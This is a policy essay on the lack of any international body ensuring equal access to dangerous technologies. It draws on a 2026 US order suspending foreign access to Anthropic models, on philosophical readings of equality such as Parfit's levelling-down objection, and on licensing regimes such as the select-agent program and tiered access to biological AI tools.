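# The absence of an international body to ensure countries equal access to dangerous technologies

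## The claim and the terms it uses

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the American AI developer Anthropic to end every foreign national's access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it complied by disabling both models for all customers. Countries that lost access had no international body to appeal to.

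The order is a recent instance of a problem that goes back at least to the first civilian nuclear reactors. Some technologies are too dangerous to give to anyone who asks but too useful to ban, so someone has to decide who may use them. Within a country, the government can decide for everyone and hold hospitals in the capital and the provinces to the same rule. No international body has the task of ensuring that countries get equal access to dangerous technologies. This claim concerns only access, since several international bodies do inspect such technologies, restrict them or advise on them. It also leaves open whether equal access would be a good thing, and what "equal" would mean between a country with ten hospitals and one with ten thousand.

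### Terms

A *dangerous technology*, which specialists often call dual-use, has valuable legitimate uses but could cause mass harm through misuse or accident. Farmers spread ammonium nitrate as fertiliser, for example, and terrorists have packed it into truck bombs. Software can also be dual-use. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) describes how researchers at a small drug company in North Carolina used AI techniques to search for toxic molecules. Within a few hours they had 40,000 candidates. Some were known poisons, such as the nerve agent VX, and the software predicted that many were far more toxic than VX. The researchers' usual work was finding medicines, so banning the tool would be a poor answer.

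A *gatekeeper* is whoever decides who may use a dangerous technology and on what conditions. For example, a pharmacist who requires a prescription for morphine is a gatekeeper. The gatekeeper may be a firm, a government or both in turn, as when a company chooses its customers and a ministry then overrules the choice.

A *holder state* is a country whose government can grant or stop access to a technology because the technology, or the firm that makes it, falls under its jurisdiction. The United States is the holder state for GPS. According to Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, it deliberately degraded the civilian signal for years, and after it stopped doing so in 2000 it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. They write that the holder states for the most capable AI models, usually called *frontier models*, are in practice the United States and China.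 The Chinese government has used its position less openly so far, but Business Standard's *AI export curbs blur the line between security and mercantilism* mentions reports that Chinese officials have met technology companies to discuss export bans on the country's best models.

*Managed access* means giving a technology only to vetted users, with stricter conditions where the risk is higher. Driving licences work this way, with one test for a car, a harder one for a lorry, and a further certificate for a petrol tanker. Anthropic followed the same pattern with two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model, and that the company released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards but released Mythos 5, which has fewer, only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

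An *export control* is a national rule that requires a licence before foreigners can receive certain goods, software, technical knowledge or access. In the 1990s the US government classed strong encryption, which now protects online payments, as a munition. Atlantic Council's *When the plug gets pulled* recounts that American companies responded by selling deliberately weakened versions abroad or by leaving foreign markets. Because the rule depends on who receives the technology, it can also apply inside the country. Lawyers call it a "deemed export" when a company gives a controlled technology to a foreign national there. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned firms that the June order could apply to their own foreign employees under this rule.

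Managed access and export control often operate together and are easy to confuse. Under managed access, the gatekeeper assesses a user's purpose, competence and record, whereas an official applying an export control looks first at nationality or destination. A careful hospital can therefore be denied a technology because of the country it is in.

### Where a mandate comes from

A national government can legislate on almost anything its constitution permits, but an international organisation can act only within its *mandate*. The mandate is the set of tasks and powers that states have given the organisation, either in its founding agreement or in a later decision.

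The leading case concerns a dangerous technology. In May 1993 the World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization (WHO), voted to ask the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, whether a state that used nuclear weapons would breach its obligations under international law, given the weapons' effects on health and the environment. The court's *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) sets out three conditions for such a request. The agency must be authorised to ask for opinions, and the WHO was. The question must be a legal one, and the judges held that it was, regardless of the politics behind it. The question must also arise within the scope of the agency's activities, and the request failed on this point. The judges reasoned that the WHO may deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons whether or not their use was lawful, so the question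 of legality fell outside the scope of its activities.

The International Court of Justice started from the observation that an international organisation's founding agreement is a treaty, through which states create a new legal person with some autonomy and entrust it with common goals. According to the court, states have general competence, while an organisation has the powers its creators give it, within limits set by the common interests they wanted to promote. The court calls this the "principle of speciality". International lawyers accept that an organisation also has implied powers, which its treaty does not list but which it needs for its listed work. An inspectorate can presumably rent laboratories on that basis, but it cannot turn itself into a supplier.

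An organisation's subject matter is therefore a poor guide to what it can do for an excluded country. The WHO had passed at least three resolutions on the effects of nuclear war before 1993, but it still was not entitled to ask its question. An official who sees an obvious need for access also cannot take on the task just because no one else has. States have to assign it, and the states that hold the technology, whose agreement matters most, are the ones that would be giving something up.

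### The argument

With these terms the claim can stand as an argument in five steps.

1. Some technologies need a gatekeeper.
2. A national government can apply one rule to everyone under its authority.
3. Its authority and its duties largely stop at the border.
4. No body above states has the task of securing equal access between countries.
5. So inequality between countries persists unless holder states choose otherwise.

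There is fairly wide agreement that AI needs a gatekeeper. The Economist's *How to make AI safe—and free of America and China* argues for release rules on the grounds that the newest models can do things like hack critical infrastructure and write recipes for bioweapons. Even Anthropic, while protesting against the June order, accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided the process is statutory, transparent and fair. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that self-policing by laboratories and professional bodies is unlikely to be enough, because norms hold while the reward for breaking them is small, and they expect that reward to be large with advanced AI.

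There are two reasons for caution. First, the danger may be smaller than advertised. The columnist in Business Standard observes that outsiders know very little about what these models can do, and that the restrictions were excellent marketing for their maker. Second, a gatekeeper can't control access once copies are widely available. The American encryption controls had largely collapsed by 2000 because the knowledge spread through academic papers and free software. *Open-weight models*, AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, raise the same problem. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a joint British and American government assessment of one such model, the Chinese Kimi K3, which completed a simulated break-in to a corporate network in one of ten attempts. The strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven, with their safeguards switched off for the test. A gatekeeper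 could therefore still restrict access to significantly more capable models, though possibly not for long. The first step is safest when limited to technologies whose best version someone can still withhold.

The argument needs only that a national government *can* apply one rule at home. It has statutes, courts, inspectors and a budget, and the laboratories have to obey it. It may not use these powers to treat people equally. The June order, for example, distinguished between citizens and foreigners living in the same American city. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) argues more broadly that AI policy frameworks deal with safety, accountability and energy but largely omit equitable access, and that no regulation assures that AI will stay accessible to all. On that account the gap exists inside countries too, although a parliament could close the domestic one by passing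 a law.

A government's power to withhold technology extends much further than its duty to answer for doing so. A minister who refuses a licence may have to answer to voters, judges and legislators at home, but hardly ever to a hospital abroad. US export jurisdiction generally attaches to the technology and the company, as the Atlantic Council points out, so an African government could not escape it by requiring an American firm to run its models on local servers. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, thinks the June order shows how little officials consider foreigners in such decisions. On his account, officials wanted the model shut down for domestic cybersecurity reasons, chose export controls because they were quick and strong, and did not seriously consider the effects on allies. He is inferring motives from outside, but the order at first contained no exemption for allies, which fits his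 reading better than it fits a considered foreign policy. The third step includes the word "largely" because states do sometimes accept duties about foreigners' access in treaties.

The fourth step asserts an absence, which is harder to establish. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, contrasts laboratories, which are subject to domestic law, with relations between states, where laws and institutions are voluntary and no overarching authority enforces them. "Voluntary" is too strong, since a treaty binds the states that join it, but joining is a choice and enforcement is often weak. No such authority appeared in the June episode, and African governments learned of the order from the news. *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* (Sevenard and Cook, 2026) reports that the European Commission acknowledged in July that non-transparent processes often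 determine whether frontier AI is available. These events cover only a few weeks and one technology, so showing that no body anywhere has the task requires going through the candidates and reading what states have asked them to do.

The four premises imply that countries without the technology depend on the states that hold it, but not that they are permanently excluded. Holder states sometimes allow access. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the United States lifted its restrictions on both models at the end of June. But the US government decided both to impose the restrictions and to lift them, and Woodward and Rogoyski accordingly describe access as a privilege that the producing state grants.

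The inference leaves out the possibility that an excluded country will try to become a holder state itself. Distrust of American control over GPS led Europe to fund Galileo, Russia to revive GLONASS and China to build BeiDou, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. The fifth step should allow for such rival systems. An excluded country can also look for leverage. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) suggests that some countries should seek a position in the AI supply chain that would make the United States reluctant to cut them off. This is consistent with the conclusion, because leverage works by changing what the holder state chooses. Neither route does much to make access more equal, since both favour countries that already have money or industry.

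### Four tests of a mandate

Whether the fourth step is true depends on what would count as a body with the task. If a mention of "benefits for all" in a preamble were enough, the step would be false at once, and if nothing short of a world government would do, it would be true and uninteresting. A usable standard lies between these. An organisation has a real mandate for equal access if it passes four tests:

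1. It covers the dangerous form of the technology.
2. It owes access to all countries under one rule.
3. It can supply the technology, or compel a holder state to supply it, without that state's case-by-case consent.
4. It has the money and staff to do so.

The history of encryption shows why the dangerous form of a technology matters. In the 1990s, foreign customers could buy American encryption, but not the kind that worked properly. Similarly, an organisation that offers training courses or AI models a few years old may do a great deal of good, but it does not change who decides on access to the strongest systems.

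A single rule for all countries can still produce different outcomes. It could require the same security precautions of every applicant and reject those that fall short, but it could not start from a list of allies. In January 2025 the US government published a framework that sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced AI technology, with eighteen close allies at the top, countries under arms embargo at the bottom and caps on imported computing power for the rest. It rescinded the framework before the main obligations took effect. The framework's criteria were public, whereas Woodward and Rogoyski could find no public criteria for the June order, but a body that administered such tiers would still fail the test. So would a body that could choose whether to help each country, because no country would be entitled to its help.

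An international body can meet the test about consent, even though organisations have only the powers that states agree to give them. A state can consent once, in a treaty, to supply on stated terms, and then it no longer decides each request. Without that earlier consent, the body could only forward requests to governments. Anthropic was in much the same position on 30 June. It had restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations with the government's approval and was still coordinating with officials about its other domestic and international partners.

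One objection is that no powerful state would sign such a treaty. Emery-Xu and colleagues give it some support by noting that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, applies its monitoring largely to regional powers, and that great powers have not submitted to anything similarly invasive. If the objection is right, it explains why no body passes the test, but it does not make the test unfair, because an excluded country is in the same position whether the missing institution is unlikely ever to exist or is merely overdue.

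An organisation needs money and staff to use its formal powers, and how much it needs depends on how it would provide access. If it built its own frontier models, it would have to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic, each of which has raised well over $100bn, according to The Economist. It would need far less to direct holder states to admit vetted users. That would mainly require people who can judge applications and check afterwards what users did, and a budget that an annoyed holder state could not stop paying.

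## What equal access between countries could mean

An international body required to give every country access under the same rule would still have to decide what to give access to and how to measure a fair share. For example, two governments can both ask for equal access when one wants its own plant and the other wants a guaranteed supply of what such a plant produces.

### Five things to have access to

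In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps. They kept the instrument secret for more than three generations, hiding it under surgical drapes while they worked. The family's patients benefited from the forceps, but other practitioners neither had the tool nor knew how to make one. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) tell this story in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* to show how much depends on how people distribute an invention.

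Countries can be in the patients' position or in the surgeons'. There are five things to which a country may or may not have access:

1. the ability to make the technology
2. its use
3. the chance to test it
4. its products
5. protection against it

An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The same machines can produce fuel for a power station or material for a bomb. South Korea runs more than twenty power reactors but has no commercial enrichment plant, so it has enriched fuel without making or using the enrichment technology. A plant in New Mexico enriches uranium with European centrifuges, but the supplier keeps the design secret, so its American hosts can use the machines without learning how to build them. A neighbouring country may get no fuel or know-how from such a plant, but it gets some protection if inspectors check whether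 the operator is making bomb material.

For vaccines, access to the product means access to doses, which most countries imported during the COVID-19 pandemic. Taking part in trials did not guarantee early supply. South African volunteers joined vaccine trials in 2020, but the country's vaccination campaign began in February 2021, two months after Britain's. A country can also be protected without having doses. Since smallpox was eradicated, countries with no vaccine factory or stockpile have been as safe from natural outbreaks as countries that have them.

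All five meanings differ when applied to an AI model that finds vulnerabilities, the software flaws attackers use to get in. Very few countries can make such a model. According to figures from the research group Epoch AI cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), roughly three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of the computing power available for AI, is in the United States and about 15% is in China. Woodward and Rogoyski say the cost of the leading edge grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, so a country can't catch up just by saving for longer.

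Britain is not a holder state for such models, but its AI Security Institute has tested the leading American ones. In a joint assessment of Kimi K3, British and American testers gave the model 41 recent flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser. It did not achieve the most serious kind of break-in with any of them, while the best closed models succeeded with an average of 20. A government learns from such tests roughly what an attacker can do with a model that anyone can download, even if its own defenders have nothing better.

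A hospital can also receive the model's products, such as a list of flaws or a software fix, without access to the model itself. Anthropic reported that a preview of its most advanced model had found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. When developers publish fixes, users everywhere can install them, but many organisations are slow to do so. Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that the immediate problem is that AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them. They also point out that the attacks seen so far exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. A country can address all of these without a frontier model.

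Much of Africa is in the weakest position. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that the continent can neither build a model like Mythos nor yet use one, and reports that no African organisation was in the programme that gave vetted users access to it. The model's builders expected similar models to spread within six to twelve months, and the paper warns that attackers would benefit before poorly funded defenders did. If this forecast is roughly right, protection has to reach these countries before access to such models does.

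Countries with equal permission to use a technology may also differ in how much they can benefit from it. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) compares users of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, by whether an agent is available to them, how good it is and how many they can run. Someone with a thousand agents, for example, can search a thousand places at once. A user may have formal access but lack the money, language support or skill to benefit from it. Sharp and colleagues write mainly about people and firms but expect similar dynamics between states. A ministry with three trained analysts can make much less use of a model than one with three hundred, even if both have a licence.

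Expanding one kind of access can reduce another. *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026), which examines how funding shapes the use of AI in research, finds that the communities least able to afford their own computing have come to rely most on systems they cannot inspect, reproduce or run locally. It concludes that subsidised access through a company's servers lets more people take part but makes them more dependent, and it recommends open-weight models and regional computing centres instead. A subsidised account is still an improvement for a country with no access at all, although the June order showed the weakness of relying on one.

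*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) found a similar confusion in calls to "democratise" AI. People used the word to mean wider use of AI, wider development, a wider spread of profits or wider participation in governance, and these goals sometimes conflict. Participation in governance is a way of deciding who gets the other three, so it belongs among the meanings of "equal".

### Five readings of "equal"

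Suppose a model can audit 1,000 critical systems a month, such as hospital networks and power grids. Country A, the holder state, has 600 of these systems, its ally B has 300, and C, a poor country, has 1,100. The model can therefore audit only half of the 2,000 systems each month. The table shows how many audits each country can use under four rules, and the share of its systems covered.

| Rule | A (600 systems) | B (300 systems) | C (1,100 systems) | Audits unused |
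|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 333 (55.5%) | 300 (100%) | 333 (30%) | 33 |
| Shares by need | 300 (50%) | 150 (50%) | 550 (50%) | 0 |
| Holder first, then ally | 600 (100%) | 300 (100%) | 100 (9%) | 0 |
| Same security criteria, which C fails | 600 (100%) | 300 (100%) | 0 | 100 |

*Equal shares* is the most literal reading, but it fits badly. B receives more audits than it has systems, while C leaves two-thirds of its systems unchecked. Passing B's spare audits to the others would raise A and C to 350 each, but C's coverage would still be only 32%. The rule gives every country the same amount regardless of need, so if it were applied to vaccines, Iceland and India would get the same number of doses.

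*Shares by need* covers half of each country's systems and wastes nothing, but someone has to define need. Counting computer systems favours C, which has many of them. A country too poor to computerise its hospitals would score low, although its patients may need help more than anyone in A does. Counting people instead would give different shares.

*Enough for each* sets a minimum for every country. If a fifth of each country's systems are ones whose failure could quickly kill people, covering them takes 120 audits in A, 60 in B and 220 in C. That leaves 600 audits, and the rule doesn't determine which countries should get them. If the minimum were 60% of every country's systems, meeting it would take 1,200 audits, but only 1,000 exist. The body could bring A and B up to that level and leave C at 42%, or bring B and C up and leave A at 27%. Two countries would have enough in either case,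 so a body that only counted such countries would have no reason to prefer one result.

*The same criteria for all applicants* sounds the fairest but gives C the least. Suppose the rule requires every user to keep the model on a secure network, and C has none. C then gets no audits and 100 go unused, whereas under open favouritism it would have received the leftover audits. The requirement may be sensible, since a thief could steal the model from a careless user, and A's officials could truthfully say that they had treated everyone alike.

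Equal access could mean *an equal say in the rules*. Gruver-Barr and LaForge (2023), in *Minding the AI Power Gap*, complained that most discussion of AI regulation took place in countries with a total of 1.3 billion people, while the 6.7 billion people in low- and middle-income countries received little attention. They wanted experts from developing countries to have an equal seat. An equal say also needs some limit on what a majority may do to the rest. With one vote per country, A and B could outvote C and choose the rule that puts the holder first. If each country's votes were proportional to its number of systems, C would have 55% of the votes and could award itself all 1,000 audits.

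### The levelling-down objection

There is one more way to treat the three countries equally, which is to switch the model off. Each then gets no audits.

Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, calls the resulting difficulty the Levelling Down Objection. If inequality is bad in itself, removing it must be an improvement in at least one respect, however it is done. When the model is switched off, A and B lose their audits and C gains nothing, yet anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself has to say that something about this is good, because the gap between them has closed. In Parfit's own, harsher example, blinding everyone who can see would remove an inequality without helping a single blind person.

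Almost nobody recommends levelling down, and an egalitarian who also cares about welfare can condemn it. Parfit's stronger objection is that there is nothing good in it to be outweighed. Something close to levelling down happened after the June order, while Anthropic had Fable 5 switched off for everyone. A hospital in Ohio and a hospital in Kenya then had equal access to the model, but the Kenyan hospital was no better off as a result.

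Some philosophers accept the implication. Larry Temkin, whom Parfit quotes, thinks a world where only some people are blind is worse in one respect than a world where everyone is, although he would not blind anybody. His essay *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* argues that the objection can be resisted. Parfit reports one of Temkin's arguments, which starts with a case where mass murderers are better off than saints. Many people think this is bad even if it makes nobody worse off. If they are right, an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone, and inequality might be bad in the same way. Parfit thought the objection had great force but was not decisive.

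More moderate egalitarians reply that they would always count levelling down as worse on balance. Parfit (2012) answered that this is not enough, because we should also reject a theory that is implausible about which facts can make an outcome better or worse. That seems to me the right way to judge a theory, but C can avoid the dispute by making a different complaint.

Parfit separates the belief that inequality is bad from the belief that it is unjust, meaning that someone has acted wrongly in producing or keeping it. A government that favours its friends when it hands out audits may be acting unfairly, and C can object to this without wishing that everyone else were cut off. But this complaint has limited reach because, as Parfit notes, many views of this kind cover only members of one community, or only those who helped to produce the goods. Under such a view, A's government must be fair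 to its own citizens but has no duty of fairness to C's hospitals.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give five arguments for the missing duty, based on human rights, beneficence, the luck of where people are born, the shared history of knowledge and the injustice of the world economy. They argue that together these give everyone a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. They distinguish this claim from a mere opportunity to benefit, from a say in how the technology is governed and from control of its risks. A claim to material benefit is strongest for products and protection, and it does not obviously entitle every country to a uranium enrichment plant.

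### Priority, sufficiency and the readings that survive

Parfit's alternative is the Priority View, which holds that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. He compares the worse off to people high on a mountain, who would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody were lower down. Similarly, an unprotected hospital in C has an urgent claim because of its own condition, however well protected hospitals in A are.

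Switching the model off does nothing for that hospital, so it has no merit under the Priority View. The view also implies that the 100 audits the security criteria leave unused should benefit C, if anyone can find a safe way to do it. Shares by need are also better under this view than putting the holder first, because the change moves 450 audits from A and B to C. If each audit does about as much good in one country as in another, and people in C are worse off, that is an improvement regardless of national borders.

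The same reasoning could support giving C more than half. If C is still the poorest after receiving 550 audits, perhaps it should have 700, or all 1,000. Parfit admits that the view doesn't specify how much extra weight the worse off should get. In practice, audits also become less valuable as a country works down its list. The first audits in A protect its emergency rooms, while the last in C might protect a parking database, so even someone who strongly favored C would not give it all the audits.

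Another reply draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's doctrine of sufficiency. *Is Harry Frankfurt's 'Doctrine of Sufficiency' Sufficient?* (2016) summarises it as the view that what matters morally is whether a person has enough, not how much others have, and finds critical problems in Frankfurt's arguments for it. Even so, the doctrine easily avoids the levelling-down objection, because turning off the model gives nobody enough. Like Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's human-rights argument, it is strong while people lack essentials and loses its force once they have them. It therefore gives little guidance on the 600 audits that remain after every country has covered its most vital systems.

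Dangerous technologies are an important exception to this, because one country's access can be another's loss. Philosophers call something a positional good when its value to its owner depends on how much others have. In *Positional Goods and Social Equality*, Cass (2023) gives the example of a bachelor's degree, which is worth less for getting a job if other applicants have better degrees. *Priority and Position* explains that if the better off must lose for the worse off to gain, someone who cares only about the worse off has a reason to level down by taking the advantage away.

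Suppose that A's intelligence service uses the model to break into C's power grid. Switching the model off for everyone would make C safer, so the objection that nobody gains would no longer apply. A universal ban on a weapon can be justified in the same way, without assuming that equality is good in itself. Whether wider access to a technology is too risky is a separate question, and the answer may differ by technology.

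Cass also explains why removing the advantage may not be the best remedy. The alternatives are to increase the supply of what people are competing for, or to make being behind less harmful. Employers could, for instance, ignore qualifications that a job doesn't require. The equivalent for C would be more audits and better-maintained systems, so that A's lead in finding flaws did C less damage. When this works, it preserves the good uses of the model, which a ban would destroy.

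Equal shares is the weakest of the five readings. It wastes audits in B while systems in C go unchecked, and neither priority nor sufficiency gives a reason to want it. Shares by need is still defensible, and Parfit thinks that distribution according to need is best understood as a form of priority. Enough for each is also defensible as a minimum, provided that another rule distributes what is left over.

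The case for an equal say still holds, for a different reason. Parfit excludes political and legal equality from his subject and thinks the demand for equality is most plausible there. Cass observes that some goods, such as winning a race, consist in a relative position, so producing more of the good can't make up for a low position. The same is true of votes. If A has three votes and C has one, doubling everyone's votes would not change C's share.

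Applying the same criteria to all applicants is still worthwhile as a guard against favouritism, but only if a country that fails a criterion is denied no more than that criterion concerns. C failed a test of whether it could keep the model secure, which is a reason to deny it the use of the model but not the products. An operator with a secure network could use the model to audit C's systems and send back the results, much as a nuclear fuel bank supplies fuel without providing an enrichment plant. C could then have its 550 audits without holding the model, although it would have to trust the operator with a list of its weak points.

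## How a national gatekeeper can equalise access at home

A national government can apply one rule to everyone under its authority, but whether this makes access more equal depends on the rule's content and who enforces it. Where no government has written a rule, the developer of a dangerous technology decides who gets access, as Anthropic did in the spring of 2026.

### A company as gatekeeper

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to make it generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Anthropic decided who could use the model for defence. It named twelve organisations: itself, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco,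 CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. It also admitted more than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software, and offered the whole group up to $100m of free use.

This selection made sense because fixes to Windows or Linux protect many people who will never use the model. Fortune (2026) reported that the partners would also share what they learned with the wider industry.

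But the selection had commercial effects too. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and their smaller competitors did not get the model. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offered Anthropic's model through their cloud services, so they were business partners of the company that chose them. This doesn't prove favouritism, since most people would put all five on a list of firms whose software matters. But an outsider could not tell whether there was any, because Anthropic described the kind of organisation it wanted without giving a threshold that would let a firm work out whether it qualified. A firm left out could complain only to Anthropic, unless it could make a competition case in court. The public, whose bank accounts and medical records were at stake, had no vote on who ran the programme.

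The best argument for private gatekeeping is that a company can act quickly. Anthropic expected rivals to catch up within a year, and a ministry starting from nothing could have spent that long drafting rules. The company also suggested that an independent third-party body might be ideal for such work in the medium term, so it apparently did not see its own role as permanent.

Anthropic's selection became more orderly. In June it admitted about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) states that each had to meet the company's security requirements, and that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The 100 million figure is closer to a criterion, although hardly any single hospital or water company could meet it. In October the company opened a programme with three levels of access that security teams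 can apply for, and began moving Glasswing members into it.

A company can therefore copy much of what a licensing office does, and could hire an outside arbitrator to hear complaints. But it can drop these arrangements when they become inconvenient, and they don't bind the next company that builds such a model. A statute applies to every developer in the country until the legislature changes it.

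### What a public licence adds

Suppose a small water company wants to use a model like Mythos to check the computers that control its pumps. A good licensing system would deal with the request in six steps:

1. The government publishes its criteria, so the company knows what it has to do before it applies.
2. Officials vet the company by checking who will use the model, for what purpose and on how secure a network.
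3. If they refuse, they give reasons. The company can then repair its network or point out the officials' mistake.
4. The company can appeal to someone who did not make the original decision.
5. Inspectors check licence holders afterwards, including large and well-connected ones.
6. The government helps applicants who cannot afford to comply.

Each step makes favouritism harder or entry easier. An official who wants to reject the water company and accept a friend's firm has to give a written reason, based on a published criterion that separates the two, and defend it on appeal. An inspector may later find that the friend's firm doesn't meet that criterion.

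### Licences for dangerous pathogens

The United States has used most of these steps since 2003 to control dangerous pathogens and toxins, which its rules call select agents. eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins* (2005), part of the online edition of US federal regulations, lists them by name, including ricin and Ebola virus. The amount of a toxin that a researcher can hold without registering depends on how dangerous it is. The limit is 1,000 milligrams for ricin but only one milligram for botulinum neurotoxin. Even below those limits, a supplier has to record who the recipient is and why they need the toxin.

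A laboratory that wants to work with select agents tells the programme which agents it wants, what it will do with them, and which rooms and staff it will use. Officials inspect the site, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) checks the records of everyone who would have access. A successful applicant receives a certificate for particular agents and activities at one location, valid for up to three years, and inspectors can then arrive unannounced.

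The 2024 annual report of the Federal Select Agent Program counts 230 registered organisations and 8,902 approved people. Universities and colleges made up 36% of the organisations, state and local government bodies 29% and companies 17%. A state health department can study plague bacteria under the same regulations as a large pharmaceutical company. The programme carried out 196 inspections that year. It barred 18 people, most often because they were in the country unlawfully or had a serious criminal conviction. By its own account, work in regulated laboratories has not killed any laboratory worker or made anyone outside ill since the programme began. This is good evidence that one set of rules can give a wide range of users access to a very dangerous technology.

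The programme does less well on appeals. A laboratory has 30 days to challenge a refusal, and the appeal goes to the Secretary of Health and Human Services, whose own department runs much of the programme. The refusal stands during the appeal. In 2024 four people appealed against being barred and none succeeded. The FBI's checks may be accurate, or the reviewers may be reluctant to overrule them, and four cases are too few to tell. US administrative law generally allows a further challenge in court and requires agencies to give brief grounds when they refuse a written application. But the regulations let officials refuse whenever they judge it necessary to protect public health and safety, which is hard to contest.

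Delay was a bigger obstacle than refusal. During 2024 the programme had 15 applications for new registrations under review, 12 of them from earlier years. It approved seven, including one from 2019, and rejected none. Applicants withdrew two, and six were still waiting at year's end. Applicants may have caused some of the delay, since a laboratory must satisfy every requirement before it gets a certificate. The office can meet a deadline when it has one. It aims to send each inspection report within 30 business days, and a separate summary from the Federal Select Agent Program shows that it did so for all 197 reports in 2024.

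Compliance can also cost some applicants much more than others. A laboratory with the most dangerous agents needs at least three security barriers. It must also show either that guards or police can arrive within 15 minutes of an alarm, or that its barriers will delay an intruder until they arrive. A university in a city may already have a police station nearby, whereas a veterinary laboratory in rural Montana may have to pay for stronger barriers. The programme offers guidance, training and technical advice, but its annual report describes no grants towards these costs.

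The government has recognised that heavy oversight can keep legitimate users out. In the federal policy behind the top tier of agents, reprinted by CustomsMobile, it warned that oversight of registered laboratories could discourage research. It told officials to identify the agents with the greatest potential for deliberate misuse and to consider shortening the rest of the list.

### Matching the checks to the risk

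A uniform check has to be strict enough for the most dangerous use, so it burdens everyone else for no benefit. Grading the checks by risk avoids this. In January 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, proposed such a system for AI tools trained on biological data. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sorts the tools into four levels. The requirements depend on a tool's level and on whether users download the whole model or send requests to the developer's computers through an application programming interface (API).

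| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General protein model without laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | Legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
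| 4, high | Trained on genomes of dangerous pathogens, with laboratory results on what variants do | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to use it |

For a low-risk tool, an institutional email address might be enough to establish a user's legitimacy. At the medium level, the developer might also check a passport and look for publications. At the high level, it might ask for grant documents or call a colleague who knows the project. Above the lowest level, API access requires one step less, because the developer can watch for suspicious requests and cut a user off.

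Carter and Butchello make equitable access one of their two central principles, alongside grading by risk. They acknowledge that tests of legitimacy often favour established, well-funded institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. A chemist at a two-year-old institute in Accra may have no famous colleagues and few publications, so an automatic check could reject her. One of the experts they interviewed wanted a person to assess such cases, and another participant wanted free or cheap access for every legitimate user. Carter and Butchello also suggest that funders offer free or low-cost computing to developers who manage access properly. Providing a model through an API also helps, because users need neither a powerful computer nor the skill to run the model themselves.

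The framework is voluntary guidance for developers, funders and the platforms that host tools, so by itself it leaves private gatekeepers in charge. Following it also takes work that earns academics little credit. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a review by an academic at the University of Virginia, points out that promotion committees reward scientists for releasing software openly, while a managed service is expensive to maintain. A government could change this by paying for the service and making it a condition of research grants.

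*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) proposes controls at an earlier stage, on the data used to train such tools. It defines five Biosecurity Data Levels, BDL-0 to BDL-4, modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories, and each level adds controls to those below it. The proposal depends on models being much less capable without the sensitive data. The University of Virginia review reports some evidence for this. Two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, did worse on tasks involving viruses when their developers had left viral data out of training.

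The strictest controls would cover new data that link a virus's genes to how easily it spreads, how severe an illness it causes or how well it evades immunity. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) compares the approach to the handling of sensitive health records and notes that most biological data would stay open. This narrow scope helps equality because a small laboratory studying crop genetics would not need to apply for access. But Yassif, writing for NTI, considers it an open question whether controls on data about human pathogens would be enough. If the controls had to cover much more of biology, many more small laboratories would face checks.

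Grading also requires someone to decide when circumstances have changed. Bloomfield and colleagues want governments to appoint expert panels that could lift restrictions during an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises a serious difficulty. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020, before most governments had begun an emergency response, and vaccine developers were soon using such data. A panel would have had to recognise the emergency before anyone knew how large it would be. Instead, the panel could set the exception in advance, for example by opening the data automatically once two countries confirm cases of an unknown disease.

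### When the gatekeeper wants the technology too

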